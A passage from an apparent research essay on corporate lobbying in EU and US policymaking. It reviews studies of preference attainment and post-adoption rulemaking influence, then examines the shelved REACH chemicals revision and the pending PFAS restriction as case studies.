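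These figures cover only six issues. Each issue has one share of citizens in favour and one against, so there are at most twelve different levels of public support. The EU legislated on five of the six, so almost every supporter of stricter policy counts as a winner. De Bruycker and Colli call their yes-or-no measure "a rather blunt tool" because it does not capture the weakening of a law, which is what many firms lobby for. For example, an oil company that opposed a directive and obtained a long transition period would count as a loser.

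The result about public opinion is still useful for thinking about revisions. Pollsters often ask whether people want cleaner air or safer products, but they seldom ask whether a reporting duty should start 16 months later, and most people probably have no opinion about that. In such cases, public support can do little to restrain a well-funded group, though De Bruycker and Colli did not test this.

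### Issues that never reach a vote

Dür and colleagues accept that their data capture only the struggle over the little that is left to decide if firms are highly influential before the Commission makes a proposal. They doubt that this fully explains their results, since business strongly opposed many of the Commission's proposals.

Stevens studied the earlier stage in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*. He interviewed 37 Commission officials and 148 representatives of interest groups about 56 issues, and looked at 818 media articles. He measured influence by comparing what groups wanted with what reached the agenda, and by asking them how influential they had been. Citizen groups did better than business, but only when they attracted media attention. Stevens thinks they can tell the Commission what the public cares about, while firms' technical expertise becomes useful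 later. If he is right, business has less of a disadvantage in a revision, where the general aim is settled and much of the argument is technical.

Some firms may also get what they want without lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* describes a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported more success even when they hardly lobbied, and on pandemic policy, reported success was higher among business groups and economically important sectors. These are the leaders' own impressions from an unusual time. But a government that worries about investment and jobs may consider a large employer's interests without being lobbied, and a study of active lobbying would miss this influence.

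### Asking for more than one expects

Preference attainment studies treat a group's stated position as the outcome it most wants. Klüver considers it plausible that groups do not systematically exaggerate. A reader who had worked in lobbying disagreed in a comment on the summary that Dür and colleagues published. The reader wrote that businesses treat lobbying as a negotiation, so they ask for more than they expect to get, and that a minor concession can be worth millions to a multinational. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), which uses 857 submissions to the EU's consultations on AI regulation, suggests that business associations with good access to officials may still amplify their concerns in public. Comparing interviews with consultation papers, as Dür and colleagues did, would not reveal exaggeration that appears in both.

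A firm that exaggerates its position can appear to lose more than it did. Suppose the firm in the worked example would be content with 4 but asks for 2. When adoption moves the rule from 1 to 7, the researcher records −4, although the firm's true score is 0. A citizen group that would be content with 7 scores +6 whether it asks for 7 or 9. In the later revision from 7 to 5, the firm scores +2 whether the researcher uses 2 or 4 as its ideal.

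The score also doesn't reflect how much money is at stake in each dispute. A firm that loses nine small disputes but wins a tenth worth more than the other nine combined may appear in the data as a frequent loser.

### If the proposal is to loosen a rule

None of these researchers tested whether the result reverses when the Commission proposes deregulation, so any answer is an inference. Dür and colleagues' argument implies that it should. They expect groups that favour change to do best, because the Commission wants its proposals to pass, and they point out that business was the Commission's main ally when the EU was removing trade barriers between its members. In a deregulatory revision, business again wants change, while citizen groups defend the existing law. Citizen groups that want to keep the law exactly as it is cannot score above zero.

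In the regression, each additional point of distance from the Commission's position lowered a group's score by 0.84 points. Firms should therefore do better when the Commission moves towards their position, if the relationship also holds for a kind of proposal that was rare in the sample.

The reversal may be only partial. Parliament's median position in the data was 90, close to that of the citizen groups, and business did worse when Parliament had an equal say with the Council. Parliament has an equal say on an omnibus that goes through the ordinary legislative procedure, so it can limit the cuts if it still sides with citizen groups, though its majority may have changed since 2010. Citizen groups also did better in disputes that divided interest groups sharply, so firms should find it harder to win a rollback that causes a public dispute than a technical amendment.

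The evidence on recent deregulation mostly concerns who takes part. Stevens warns that business may regain the upper hand now that simplification is high on the EU's agenda. According to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda*, business made up 79% of participants on average in the Commission's reality checks and implementation dialogues, meetings where it looks for rules to simplify. The Good Lobby's *How is corporate lobbying shaping the EU's sustainability agenda* (2025) describes research by Social LobbyMap, which examined 109 companies and trade associations and concluded that energy, finance, and oil and gas associations had pushed to weaken the EU's rules on human rights and environmental checks in supply chains. The Good Lobby campaigns on these issues, and neither page compares the outcome with a baseline.

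Lobbyists seem to follow the power to set the agenda. The Council's presidency rotates among the member states every six months in a fixed order, so lobbying cannot determine who holds it. In *Lobbying and Rotating Leadership*, van Gruisen (2026) found that Dutch lobbying firms earned more than expected, based on a comparison with similar businesses, while the Netherlands held the presidency in 2016. Clients evidently thought the access was worth paying for, but the revenue figures cannot show whether they got the policies they wanted.

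A direct test would apply the same score to a sample of proposals that loosen existing laws. Rodríguez Molina's *Coalition Networks and Lobbying Success* describes a partial version of this test. It follows EU laws adopted during the 2019–2024 parliamentary term and measures, at each stage, whether the text moved closer to what businesses had asked for in their submissions. The abstract gives a hypothesis but no results. To show whether the balance between businesses and citizen groups shifts, the study would also need to cover citizen groups and follow the laws into their first revision.

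## Studies of lobbying after a law has passed

People who say that firms gain influence after a law is adopted may mean that firms lobby more than before, that they outnumber other groups, or that they change more of the outcome. A study can support one of these claims without settling the others. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where lobbyists must report which bills they worked on and when, and agencies publish their draft rules and the comments they receive.

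### How much lobbying comes after the vote

The political scientist Hye Young You analysed 633,731 reports that American lobbyists filed between 1998 and 2012. For "Ex Post Lobbying", a chapter of *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You, 2014), she selected 174 mostly controversial laws from 2001 to 2010 and found 76,641 cases in which a report named one of them. She then compared the quarter in which the lobbying took place with the date of Congress's final vote on that law.

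You summarises the result as "almost half" of bill-specific lobbying coming after the vote. The share is 44% if she leaves out cases where the lobbying and the vote fell in the same quarter, because she cannot tell which came first. It is 37% if she counts all of those cases as lobbying before the vote. Groups spent about as much per issue after the vote ($51,007 on average) as before it ($50,175).

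The share varies widely from law to law. It was 17% for laws of the 2001–2002 Congress and 49% for those of 2009–2010. The average across laws was only 23%. The overall figure is much higher because a few laws attracted thousands of reports, and groups kept lobbying on those for longer.

Some of this late lobbying may have concerned the next law. Congress passes spending bills every year, and a lobbyist who names last year's bill may be working on the new one. Hye Young You checked this by separating spending bills from laws that run for several years, and the timing of lobbying looked much the same in both groups.

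Her figures probably understate lobbying after the vote. They stop in 2012, when agencies were still writing many of the rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation. They also leave out much of the lobbying of agencies, because American disclosure law lets many advocates describe that work as legal practice (Libgober and Carpenter 2024, *Lawyers as Lobbyists*). Complete records might show more lobbying after the vote than before it, but nobody has established this.

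Cezar (2024), in *Politics beyond institutional design*, gives a similar figure for the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA in 2020. About 30% of the lobbying on it took place after Congress approved it.

### Why groups lobby late

Hye Young You argues that firms' reasons to lobby after a law passes depend on the kind of benefit it provides. A tariff helps a whole industry as soon as it becomes law, while a subsidy may help only the firms that persuade an agency to include them. Congress often lets agencies decide which firms qualify, so firms have a reason to lobby again when the agencies start writing rules.

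In her model, a firm's gain before lobbying costs is

gain = β × α × Π + (1 − β) × P × Π

Here Π is what the law is worth to the industry, β is the part of this that reaches every firm automatically, and α is the firm's market share. P is the fraction of the remainder that the firm wins during implementation, which depends on its size and effort relative to those of the other firms that lobby at that stage.

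Suppose a law is worth $100 million to an industry, and 40% of that goes to all firms automatically, in proportion to market share. A firm with a tenth of the market receives $4 million without lobbying. If it lobbies over the rules, and its only rival in doing so has 40% of the market and makes the same effort, it also wins a fifth of the remaining $60 million, or $12 million. If every firm lobbies, it wins $6 million instead. The firm therefore has little reason to help pass the law, which the largest companies will probably push through anyway, but good reason to lobby over the rules afterwards.

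The same reasoning applies when an industry opposes a law. Defeating the bill would help every firm, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Once the law has passed, each firm can seek a favourable definition or an exemption for itself. Two derivatives exchanges, the CME Group and the IntercontinentalExchange, both opposed Dodd-Frank and then fought each other over its limits on trading positions.

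You expects late lobbying to concentrate on laws that leave a lot unsettled, and her examples support this. Of 205 lobbying reports on a tax law from the 2005–2006 Congress, 171 described lobbying after the vote, while none of the 25 on a nuclear agreement with India did. But her model takes a law's vagueness as given, and she acknowledges that lobbyists may have worked for that vagueness.

She also expects smaller firms to concentrate on implementation. Among companies that lobbied on Dodd-Frank, small and medium-sized ones filed 51% of their reports after the vote, compared with 40% for large ones and 42% for trade associations. Large firms still filed roughly nine times as many reports after the vote as the smaller firms did. The data included 457 large firms and only 66 small and medium-sized ones.

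After a law passes, lobbyists contact Congress as well as agencies, because legislators can pressure the officials who write the rules. By You's count, about 46% of contacts after the vote were with Congress. The electrical workers' union, for example, asked Congress to delay air pollution rules that it said could eliminate 50,000 jobs.

Cezar thinks defeat can also bring groups back to lobbying, and tests this on the USMCA's labour provisions. American business associations had opposed trade sanctions for labour violations in the 1990s, and later accepted them on condition that new agreements copied the terms of old ones. The USMCA went further by presuming that a labour violation affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise, and by setting up a faster procedure for complaints.

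In June 2020 the US trade representative's office published interim guidelines on how to file such complaints. The guidelines were not binding, so Cezar would have expected business to ignore them, but five associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Retail Federation, sent comments. They wanted complainants to try Mexican remedies first, and they wanted a clear definition of "sufficient, credible evidence". Cezar doesn't compare these requests with the final guidelines of June 2023, so the case is evidence that the losing side tried again but doesn't show whether it succeeded.

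He also ran a statistical analysis of lobbying on American trade agreements. Each of its 1,435 observations covers one group's lobbying on one agreement in one year. Groups that had lobbied before Congress approved an agreement filed 8% to 18% more lobbying reports afterwards than groups that had not. Membership organisations, such as trade associations and unions, filed roughly a tenth fewer than individual companies. Spending was higher when the implementing rules were more complicated, but this pattern was consistent only among the half of organisations that spent most. That last estimate is uncertain because the United States has signed few trade agreements and the complexity of the rules varies mainly between them.

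### Who takes part in writing the rules

Under a 1946 law, American agencies must publish most draft rules, invite comments and consider the substantive ones before issuing a final version. This leaves a public record of who took part.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Organisations representing the people the rules were meant to protect sent a few general comments and attended few of the meetings.

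In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a working draft, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) gathered the largest collection of comments, 264,709 on 239 sets of Dodd-Frank rules from seven financial regulators. They matched 52,672 of these to 5,869 organisations whose finances they could trace, and compared those organisations with 27,064 similar ones that had not commented. Richer organisations were more likely to comment, even among banks, and commercial banks were more likely to comment than non-profit ones such as credit unions.

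Individuals send huge numbers of comments, but most are form letters written by campaigns. Firms send more than any other group of the long, technical comments that an agency must answer if its rule is to survive in court.

Business also outnumbers other groups before a law passes, as it did in Dür and colleagues' EU data, so showing that the balance shifts requires comparing the two stages. You's data allow a rough comparison. Ideological and single-issue groups did 27% of their lobbying after the vote, compared with an average of 31% for all sectors and about 40% for agriculture and energy. Campaigners therefore seem to leave a little earlier than average, but the defence industry left much earlier, with 14% of its lobbying after the vote.

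Firms also have very unequal access to regulators. Dodd-Frank capped the debit card fees of large banks and exempted banks with assets under $10 billion, but small banks still worried that the cap would become the norm for all banks. While writing the rule, Federal Reserve officials met individually with several large banks but with no small ones. They did not adopt the two-tier fee schedule that the small banks' association had proposed.

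### Whether comments change the rules

Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001 to see whether the final rules moved in the direction the commenters wanted. Only comments from business had an important influence. Business also had more influence on rules where it made up a larger share of the commenters.

The White House reviews many rules before agencies issue them, and interest groups lobby during this review too. According to a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger public protections, a 2015 study by Haeder and Yackee found that more lobbying at this stage was associated with larger changes to the rules, and that the process tended to favour business.

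Carpenter and colleagues measured success by looking for phrases of ten or more words that appeared in a comment and in the final rule but not in the draft. Richer organisations had more of their text repeated in the final rule, but organisations with more members did not. The number of technical terms and legal citations in a comment explained much of the advantage of wealth, while campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little.

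The measure picks up real changes to rules. Occupy the SEC, an activist group, wrote one of the five highest-scoring comments. It asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to extend a restriction on banks' investments to their senior employees, and the SEC did so. The highest-scoring comment, which a law firm wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce and others, included a marked-up copy of the draft rule. But the researchers also count the introduction to a final rule, where the agency replies to comments and may repeat an argument without accepting it.

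Studies of the SEC may disagree about the effect of lobbying resources partly because an agency can cite an organisation without giving it what it wants. Ban and You, whose work Carpenter and colleagues review, found that the SEC was more likely to mention organisations by name if they devoted more resources to lobbying. Rashin studied thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no link between an organisation's resources and its success in changing the rules.

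*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a more recent study that compared commenters' views with the SEC's proposed and adopted rules. When firms and small investors disagreed, the investors were about 4.4 percentage points less likely to see an outcome that matched their views, a modest gap. Firms that met SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to agree with the proposed rule. If meetings cause this, firms get some of what they want before the SEC publishes a draft, and studies that start from the draft don't measure that influence.

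Groups outside industry sometimes succeed too. Devin Judge-Lord coded 182 American rulemakings for *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*. Local community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get what they asked for, but agencies were more likely to make substantive changes when public interest lawyers raised the same kind of concern. Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond most to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Public pressure campaigns look less promising. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* reports that coalitions do better when they mobilise more members of Congress, but that those members mostly side with business-led coalitions.

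The evidence in these studies is stronger for the claim that firms change outcomes after adoption than for the claim that they are more successful after adoption than before it. None of the studies measures what the same groups obtained in Congress, and most compare the final rule with the agency's draft. Like Klüver's baseline, this comparison makes firms look successful whenever officials soften a strict draft.

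### An EU directive after adoption

Truijens and Hanegraaff (2024), in *It ain't over 'til it's over*, ask how influence carries over from one stage of policymaking to the next. They criticise research on EU lobbying for usually covering a single stage, which means it can miss later reversals of a group's wins or losses. They also argue that the implementation process may favour business and well-resourced organisations over smaller groups and NGOs.

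They illustrate this with the Industrial Emissions Directive, which regulates pollution from large plants. The directive requires permits based on the "best available techniques" but leaves later documents to define those techniques for each industry. *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024), from EEB, a network of environmental groups, explains that these reference documents form the basis of permits for the largest installations. The Commission then turns the documents' main conclusions into implementing acts through comitology.

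Experts draft the documents through an office in Seville. Under an earlier directive with the same system, the participants were the Commission, member states, companies and their associations, environmental organisations, research institutes and regulators (Koutalakis 2005). Lange (2009) traces how the participants' interests shaped decisions about which techniques counted as best. Campaigners can take part, but the work goes on for years, industry by industry, and the operators have the data on what their plants emit and what cleaner equipment costs. A company needs to follow only the document for its own industry, while an environmental group that wants to influence the whole system has to follow all of them.

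Truijens and Hanegraaff offer their case as evidence that the argument is plausible and call for research on the whole policy cycle. A study of one directive cannot show how often early results are overturned. Pollution permits may also be unusually favourable to industry, since the standard depends on what existing plants can achieve.

Little other evidence exists on lobbying over the EU's delegated and implementing acts. *Watchdog warns EU climate policy risks capture by corporate lobbying* (bne IntelliNews, February 2026) reports a campaign group's claim that companies were gaining influence as EU climate rules moved into implementation, partly through privileged access to technical working groups. Industry groups replied that they were essential partners in keeping the transition competitive. The article gives no figures for companies' access or success before implementation, so it cannot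 show whether their influence grew.

### Applying American findings to the EU

The percentages are unlikely to carry over. Lee and Stuckatz (2023), in *Mobilization and Strategies*, compared lobbying on the USMCA in the United States and Canada, which have similar disclosure rules, and found very different patterns even within the same industry. Trade associations, in-house lobbyists and contacts with the executive played a larger part in Canada. *Comparing firm-centric trade policy lobbying across the Atlantic* (2026) finds similarities and differences between the United States and the EU from 2014 to 2018, but it covers trade policy in general.

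Nobody could repeat You's count with the EU's Transparency Register, which does not record how much a group lobbied on each law in each quarter. Detailed comments may matter less in the EU than in the US, and contacts with national officials on the committees may matter more. An American agency that ignores a serious technical objection risks losing in court, which gives firms a strong reason to pay for detailed submissions. The Commission usually invites feedback on draft delegated and implementing acts for four weeks, but it has no comparable duty to answer each objection.

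The incentive that You describes should carry over better to the EU, because it depends only on how much a law leaves open. EU safety laws leave much to later documents, from decisions on which chemicals to list as hazardous to the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Business also did better in Dür and colleagues' data when Parliament was only consulted, and Parliament has no veto over implementing acts. Firms therefore probably gain from implementation in the EU too, though by how much is unknown. The American studies are also about agencies filling in the details of new duties, mostly in finance and the environment, so they are a weaker guide to what happens when legislators reopen the law itself.

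## The REACH chemicals regulation as a case

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, has been in force since 2007, long enough to see how officials have applied it over time and what happened when the Commission tried to revise it.

REACH stands for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more data. Kostić and Koekkoek (2025), two Dutch members of parliament who followed the law's revision for their chamber, describe the principle as "no data, no market" in *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship*.

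Authorities can then limit a dangerous substance through authorisation or restriction. Authorisation bans the use of a listed substance in the EU unless a firm obtains permission, and the firm must show that its use is safe. A restriction limits how firms make, sell or use a substance and can also cover imported goods, but the Commission or a member state must first show that the restriction is necessary.

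Industry strongly opposed REACH. According to a study for the German industry federation BDI, Germany could lose 2.35 million jobs in the worst case. In September 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany wrote to the Commission's president with concerns about competitiveness. A month later the Commission published its proposal, which no longer required firms to register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics, and required less data on substances made in small amounts. Both issues came up again in 2020.

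Margot Wallström, the commissioner who oversaw the drafting of REACH, had drawn attention to industrial chemicals by having her blood tested for them. In July 2026 she warned about the chemicals lobby again and said she recognised its tactics (Pogorzelska, 2026, *Margot Wallström varnar för kemikalielobbyn*).

### How a substance reaches the Candidate List

The EU can require authorisation only for substances on its Candidate List. To qualify, a substance must be "of very high concern", for example because it causes cancer, damages fertility, or persists in the environment and builds up in living things. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, submits a dossier, and anyone can comment on it for 45 days. If nobody objects, the substance goes on the list. Otherwise a committee of national representatives considers the comments and decides.

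After another consultation, ECHA recommends some of these substances for the Authorisation List, and the Commission makes the final decision. Each substance on that list has a "sunset date", after which firms need an authorisation to keep selling or using it.

Few dossiers fail. By February 2020, member states had withdrawn or the committee had rejected only about 6% of them, and the committee had disagreed over about 4%. Yet the Candidate List held just 303 substances, although in 2013 officials had expected REACH to deal with about 1,500. The list is probably short mainly because governments don't submit more dossiers. If a firm persuades its government not to propose a substance, researchers have no consultation or vote to study.

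### Which substances get listed

Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson (2022) studied what predicts whether a substance is listed. They compared the 303 listed substances with all 22,425 that firms had registered by February 2020. They also used two expert-compiled lists of hazardous chemicals that have no legal force. The SIN ("Substitute It Now") list has 999 substances and comes from ChemSec, a non-profit that campaigns for safer alternatives. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's PRIO list has 1,938.

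For each substance, they recorded the hazards firms had reported, the tonnage, the number of scientific publications, and the number of countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) where firms made or imported it. They then used logistic regressions to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of listing when the others stay the same.

In the comparison with all registered substances, the odds of listing were 520 times lower for substances that every country made or imported than for those that none did. The odds were 184 times higher for substances with the top score for causing cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm than for those with the bottom score, and 46 times lower for substances with no publications than for very well-studied ones. Firms in the area did not make or import 144 of the 303 listed substances.

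The odds of listing are the chance of listing divided by the chance of no listing. Suppose a substance that nobody makes has a 50% chance of being listed, so its odds are 1. If the odds fall by a factor of 520, the chance drops to about 0.19%, which makes listing about 260 times less likely. The odds and the chance fall by similar factors only when listing is already rare. For instance, the same fall in odds cuts a 1% chance to about 0.002%.

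The figure of 520 also compares two extremes. The researchers used the square root of the number of countries, so each additional country makes less difference than the one before. If the scale runs from none to all 30 countries, a substance made in one country has odds about three times lower than a substance made in none, and a substance made in eight has odds about 25 times lower.

The comparison group is a bigger problem. Firms register what they make or import, so nearly all of the 22,425 substances should have at least one producing or importing country. But a member state can propose a substance that nobody has registered. Part of the gap probably comes from how the comparison works rather than from regulators avoiding commercially important chemicals.

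The two expert lists have less of this problem, and comparisons with them give mixed results. Substances on the Candidate List are made in smaller quantities than those on the SIN list, as expected if producers had successfully resisted, but in more countries. They are made in larger quantities than those on the PRIO list, and the number of countries makes no significant difference in that comparison. Resistance should be strongest for the Authorisation List, because listing there can lead to a ban. The regressions show a larger effect of production for that list, but the simple share of substances that nobody in the area makes or imports is slightly lower, at 36 of 86.

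Coria and colleagues suggest two explanations for the 144 substances. Governments may pick "low-hanging fruit", chemicals known to be hazardous but that no European firm will defend. Or they may want to stop firms from adopting these chemicals as replacements for ones the EU already controls, which would be a sensible precaution. Germany and Sweden made many of the proposals, and both have long supported stricter rules, partly to spare their own firms a competitive disadvantage. The researchers say their model cannot establish causes and that they could not observe the political bargaining. They also did not study restrictions, so governments may have used those to control some widely used chemicals.

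The study is decent evidence that the Candidate List takes few chemicals off the market, but only weak evidence that lobbying is the reason.

### The revision, 2020 to 2026

In October 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH as part of its Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, which emphasized better protection for people and the environment. The Commission wanted firms to register polymers and supply more data on low-volume substances. It also considered faster bans on harmful chemicals in consumer products and a mixture assessment factor, a safety margin that accounts for people's exposure to many chemicals at once.

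The Commission first planned to publish a proposal in 2022 but repeatedly postponed it. Kostić and Koekkoek found that by 2025 a new Commission was mainly interested in simplifying the rules and making the industry more competitive, and that it had become unclear which parts of the 2020 plan would survive.

A few years before 2025, Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, was willing to make concessions on polymers, low-volume substances and mixtures. Kostić and Koekkoek report that it was much less willing by 2025. A study that compared the outcome only with Cefic's 2025 position would miss this change and would probably overstate how much the association stood to lose from the original plan.

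In September 2025 the Commission sent a draft to its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which rejected it on the 26th, delaying the revision. In October the heads of government called for a revision to boost the chemical sector's competitiveness, and in December the Council asked the Commission to modernise REACH and fully implement the 2020 strategy. In February 2026 observers still expected a proposal later that year.

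Weizman (2026) reported in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* that by 18 March the Commission was preparing to change the rules without the normal legislative procedure. On 27 April the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told Parliament's environment committee that the Commission would not propose the revision. She argued that firms needed legal certainty and that this was a bad time to reopen REACH.

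### Meetings and matching demands

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reviewed published records of the meetings that the Commission's president and other relevant commissioners held in 2025. It counted 93 with industry, only five of which seemed to support a more progressive revision. The number of meetings with non-governmental organisations is usually given as 14, but Food Packaging Forum's *Analysis shows ongoing lobbying efforts from chemicals industry against REACH revision* (2026) gives both 14 and 19. Either way, industry had more than 80% of the meetings.

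This is similar to the 79% business share that The Good Lobby found in the Commission's reality checks and implementation dialogues. But the chemical industry has thousands of companies, which may simply ask for more meetings. Without a count for 2020, when the Commission was planning a stricter law, it is also impossible to tell whether industry's access had grown.

On 3 April 2025, the Commission presented CARACAL, its expert group of national chemicals authorities, with ideas for revising REACH. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission’s proposals for revising REACH regulation* (2025), the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, found that these ideas included seven of Cefic's ten proposals, and it took this as a sign that the Commission was too close to the lobby.

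This striking overlap matters more than the meeting count because it concerns the content of the plans, but it does not show that the Commission took the ideas from Cefic. Some simplifications had wider support. The environmental group WECF wanted a simpler REACH so that governments could regulate dangerous substances more easily, and makers of paints and detergents wanted digital safety data sheets. Environmental and health groups had also published eight joint demands in 2022. Counting how many of those appeared in the same presentation would show whether the Commission favoured Cefic or drew on all sides.

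Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that Cefic and the German chemical industry association VCI supported the decision to shelve the revision. The overlap makes this harder to explain, because a revision should have been good for Cefic if the Commission had accepted most of its proposals. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks that after twenty years the industry has learned to live with REACH and exploit its weaknesses. The industry also still opposed several ideas under discussion, including polymer registration and the mixture factor. Cefic probably also preferred the existing law to the risk, described in the agenda-setting models, that legislators would tighten it once it was reopened.

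Whether this counts as a win for Cefic depends on the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that REACH stands at 6 on the strictness scale, the 2020 plan would have raised it to 8, the 2025 ideas would have lowered it to 5, and Cefic's ideal is 4. The law stays at 6, so Cefic scores +2 against the 2020 plan, 0 against the existing law and −1 against the 2025 ideas. This is why both sides can describe the same decision so differently.

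### Energy prices, closures and legal certainty

The industry had serious problems. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a paper its presidency wrote for environment ministers that June, lists rising energy and raw material costs, dependence on imports for critical inputs, and stronger competition from abroad, including from producers that ignore EU rules. The Commission's action plan of July 2025 had already created a Critical Chemicals Alliance to identify plants at risk of closing. Firms deciding whether to invest in a European plant want to know what the rules will be, and a full revision could have taken years to negotiate and apply.

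The Commission has not applied the argument about legal certainty consistently, which makes it less convincing. In 2025, to cut costs, it proposed an omnibus for the same industry that reopened the EU's rules on classifying, labelling and packaging chemicals. Ministers approved the result in November 2026. It moves the start of the revised labelling rules from 1 January 2028 to 1 January 2030, extending an earlier delay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). Postponing a labelling duty is much quicker than rewriting REACH, though, and firms that want a delay seldom complain about the uncertainty it creates.

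Competitiveness alone does not explain the decision either. Six months earlier, heads of government had asked for a revision in the name of competitiveness, so the same concern had supported both simplifying REACH and leaving it unrevised. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), attributes the outcome to growing pressure from political parties and member states, notably Germany. This does not rule out lobbying, because the chemical industry also lobbies national governments. But Germany has a large chemical industry, and its government might well have worried about plant closures without any lobbying from VCI.

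The Commission's priorities had already changed before it held most of the meetings that Corporate Europe Observatory counted. The energy and trade problems were real, and many politicians had turned against new environmental rules. These causes were probably enough to stop the stricter law planned in 2020. Lobbying more plausibly explains why the Commission did not then propose a milder revision, since the industry was asking it to drop the revision entirely. Testing this would require the Scrutiny Board's opinion, the rejected draft and the Commission's internal notes from the winter of 2025–2026. If those notes show that officials had given up on the revision before Cefic and VCI asked them to, lobbying mattered much less than campaigners think.

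### Changing the annexes instead

The Commission now plans to simplify and update REACH by using comitology to amend the annexes, which contain most of the technical detail. The presidency's paper suggests updating the data firms must supply at registration to cover newly defined types of hazard, and making safety data sheets digital and uniform. Squire Patton Boggs thinks the Commission could still ask for more data on low-volume substances, but that polymer registration and changes to the authorisation procedure are no longer under consideration. The title of Lorusso (2026), *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, suggests that chemicals consultants were still asking in September 2026 whether the mixture factor had survived.

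Parliament has a limited role in this route, although the law firm describes it as not involving Parliament. REACH still uses an older form of comitology for its annexes, under which Parliament can block a draft but not amend it. It blocked one in 2020, when the Commission wanted to let recycled PVC contain lead. Parliament can therefore stop the Commission from weakening an annex, but it cannot add polymers or anything else the Commission leaves out.

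Annex changes can also be demanding. Squire Patton Boggs points out that the Commission added new hazard classes to the EU's classification rules by changing an annex, and that these classes had large effects. An industry that prefers comitology because it attracts less attention may not always like the result.

### The restriction on "forever chemicals"

The largest decision pending under REACH concerns PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and break down extremely slowly. They are in waterproof clothing, non-stick pans, food packaging and firefighting foam, and researchers have linked some of them to cancer and infertility. In 2021 five European countries announced that they would propose restricting the whole family. According to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* (2026), the family includes around 14,000 substances, used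 in virtually every industrial sector.

The PFAS restriction gives each sector a reason to lobby for its own exemption, or derogation, as Hye Young You's model would predict. ECHA's six-month consultation in 2023 drew more than 5,600 comments. Much of the argument is now about whether alternatives exist and what a phase-out would cost, and the firms that use PFAS know most about both.

ECHA's committee for risk assessment concluded in March 2026 that existing rules were insufficient and that the EU should act. Its committee for socio-economic analysis agreed in a draft opinion but supported targeted exemptions. Environmental groups asked that exemptions be few and strictly time-limited (EEB, *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”*, 2026). The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process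 began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026).

The Commission must now draft the restriction. In April Roswall said that the proposal could still come by the end of 2026, but Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date. The final list of exemptions will be better evidence of how much industry has won than the length of the process. The delay has an obvious explanation other than lobbying, since no previous REACH restriction covered so many substances and uses.

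So far the experts have not removed all the substance from the proposed PFAS restriction, and shelving the REACH revision did not stop it. It benefits from organised supporters, including the governments that proposed it, and from heavy press coverage of PFAS contamination. Polymer registration has less organised support and less press coverage.

### What stays in place when nothing changes

The pan coating PTFE is a PFAS and a polymer. Because REACH exempts polymers from registration, PTFE's makers do not have to supply the hazard data the law requires for other chemicals. The 2020 plan would have started to close this gap, but shelving the revision left the 2003 exemption in place without any legislator voting in 2026 to keep it.

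The European Court of Auditors described the consequences in November 2026 in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). Most PFAS remain unregistered, so the authorities know little about their risks. One in three member states does not check whether firms comply with the existing PFAS restrictions. According to Huppe's (2026) report on the audit, *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*, a restriction takes about five years on average, during which firms can replace the substance with a similar one that may be just as harmful.

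Leaving the rules unrevised also has some cost for European firms. Inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Of the restricted substances they checked, 16% broke the rules. The shelved revision was meant to make importers comply more often, which would have helped European manufacturers that already pay to comply. The Commission has promised stricter enforcement without new legislation, but had given few details when it dropped the revision.

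The Commission can also drop individual plans without a vote. Its roadmap of future REACH restrictions used to list "PVC and its additives" as a whole. *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* (Szombathy, 2026) reports that the 2026 version replaces this with follow-up on specific groups of substances. This narrower work may be better targeted and may still lead to some bans, but a broad restriction on PVC is no longer planned.

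A broad proposal can also delay narrower ones. The auditors found that nobody had started a new EU restriction on any PFAS since the five countries proposed restricting the whole family. Until the EU adopts that proposal, firms can keep making and selling most of these chemicals.

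## The GDPR as a case

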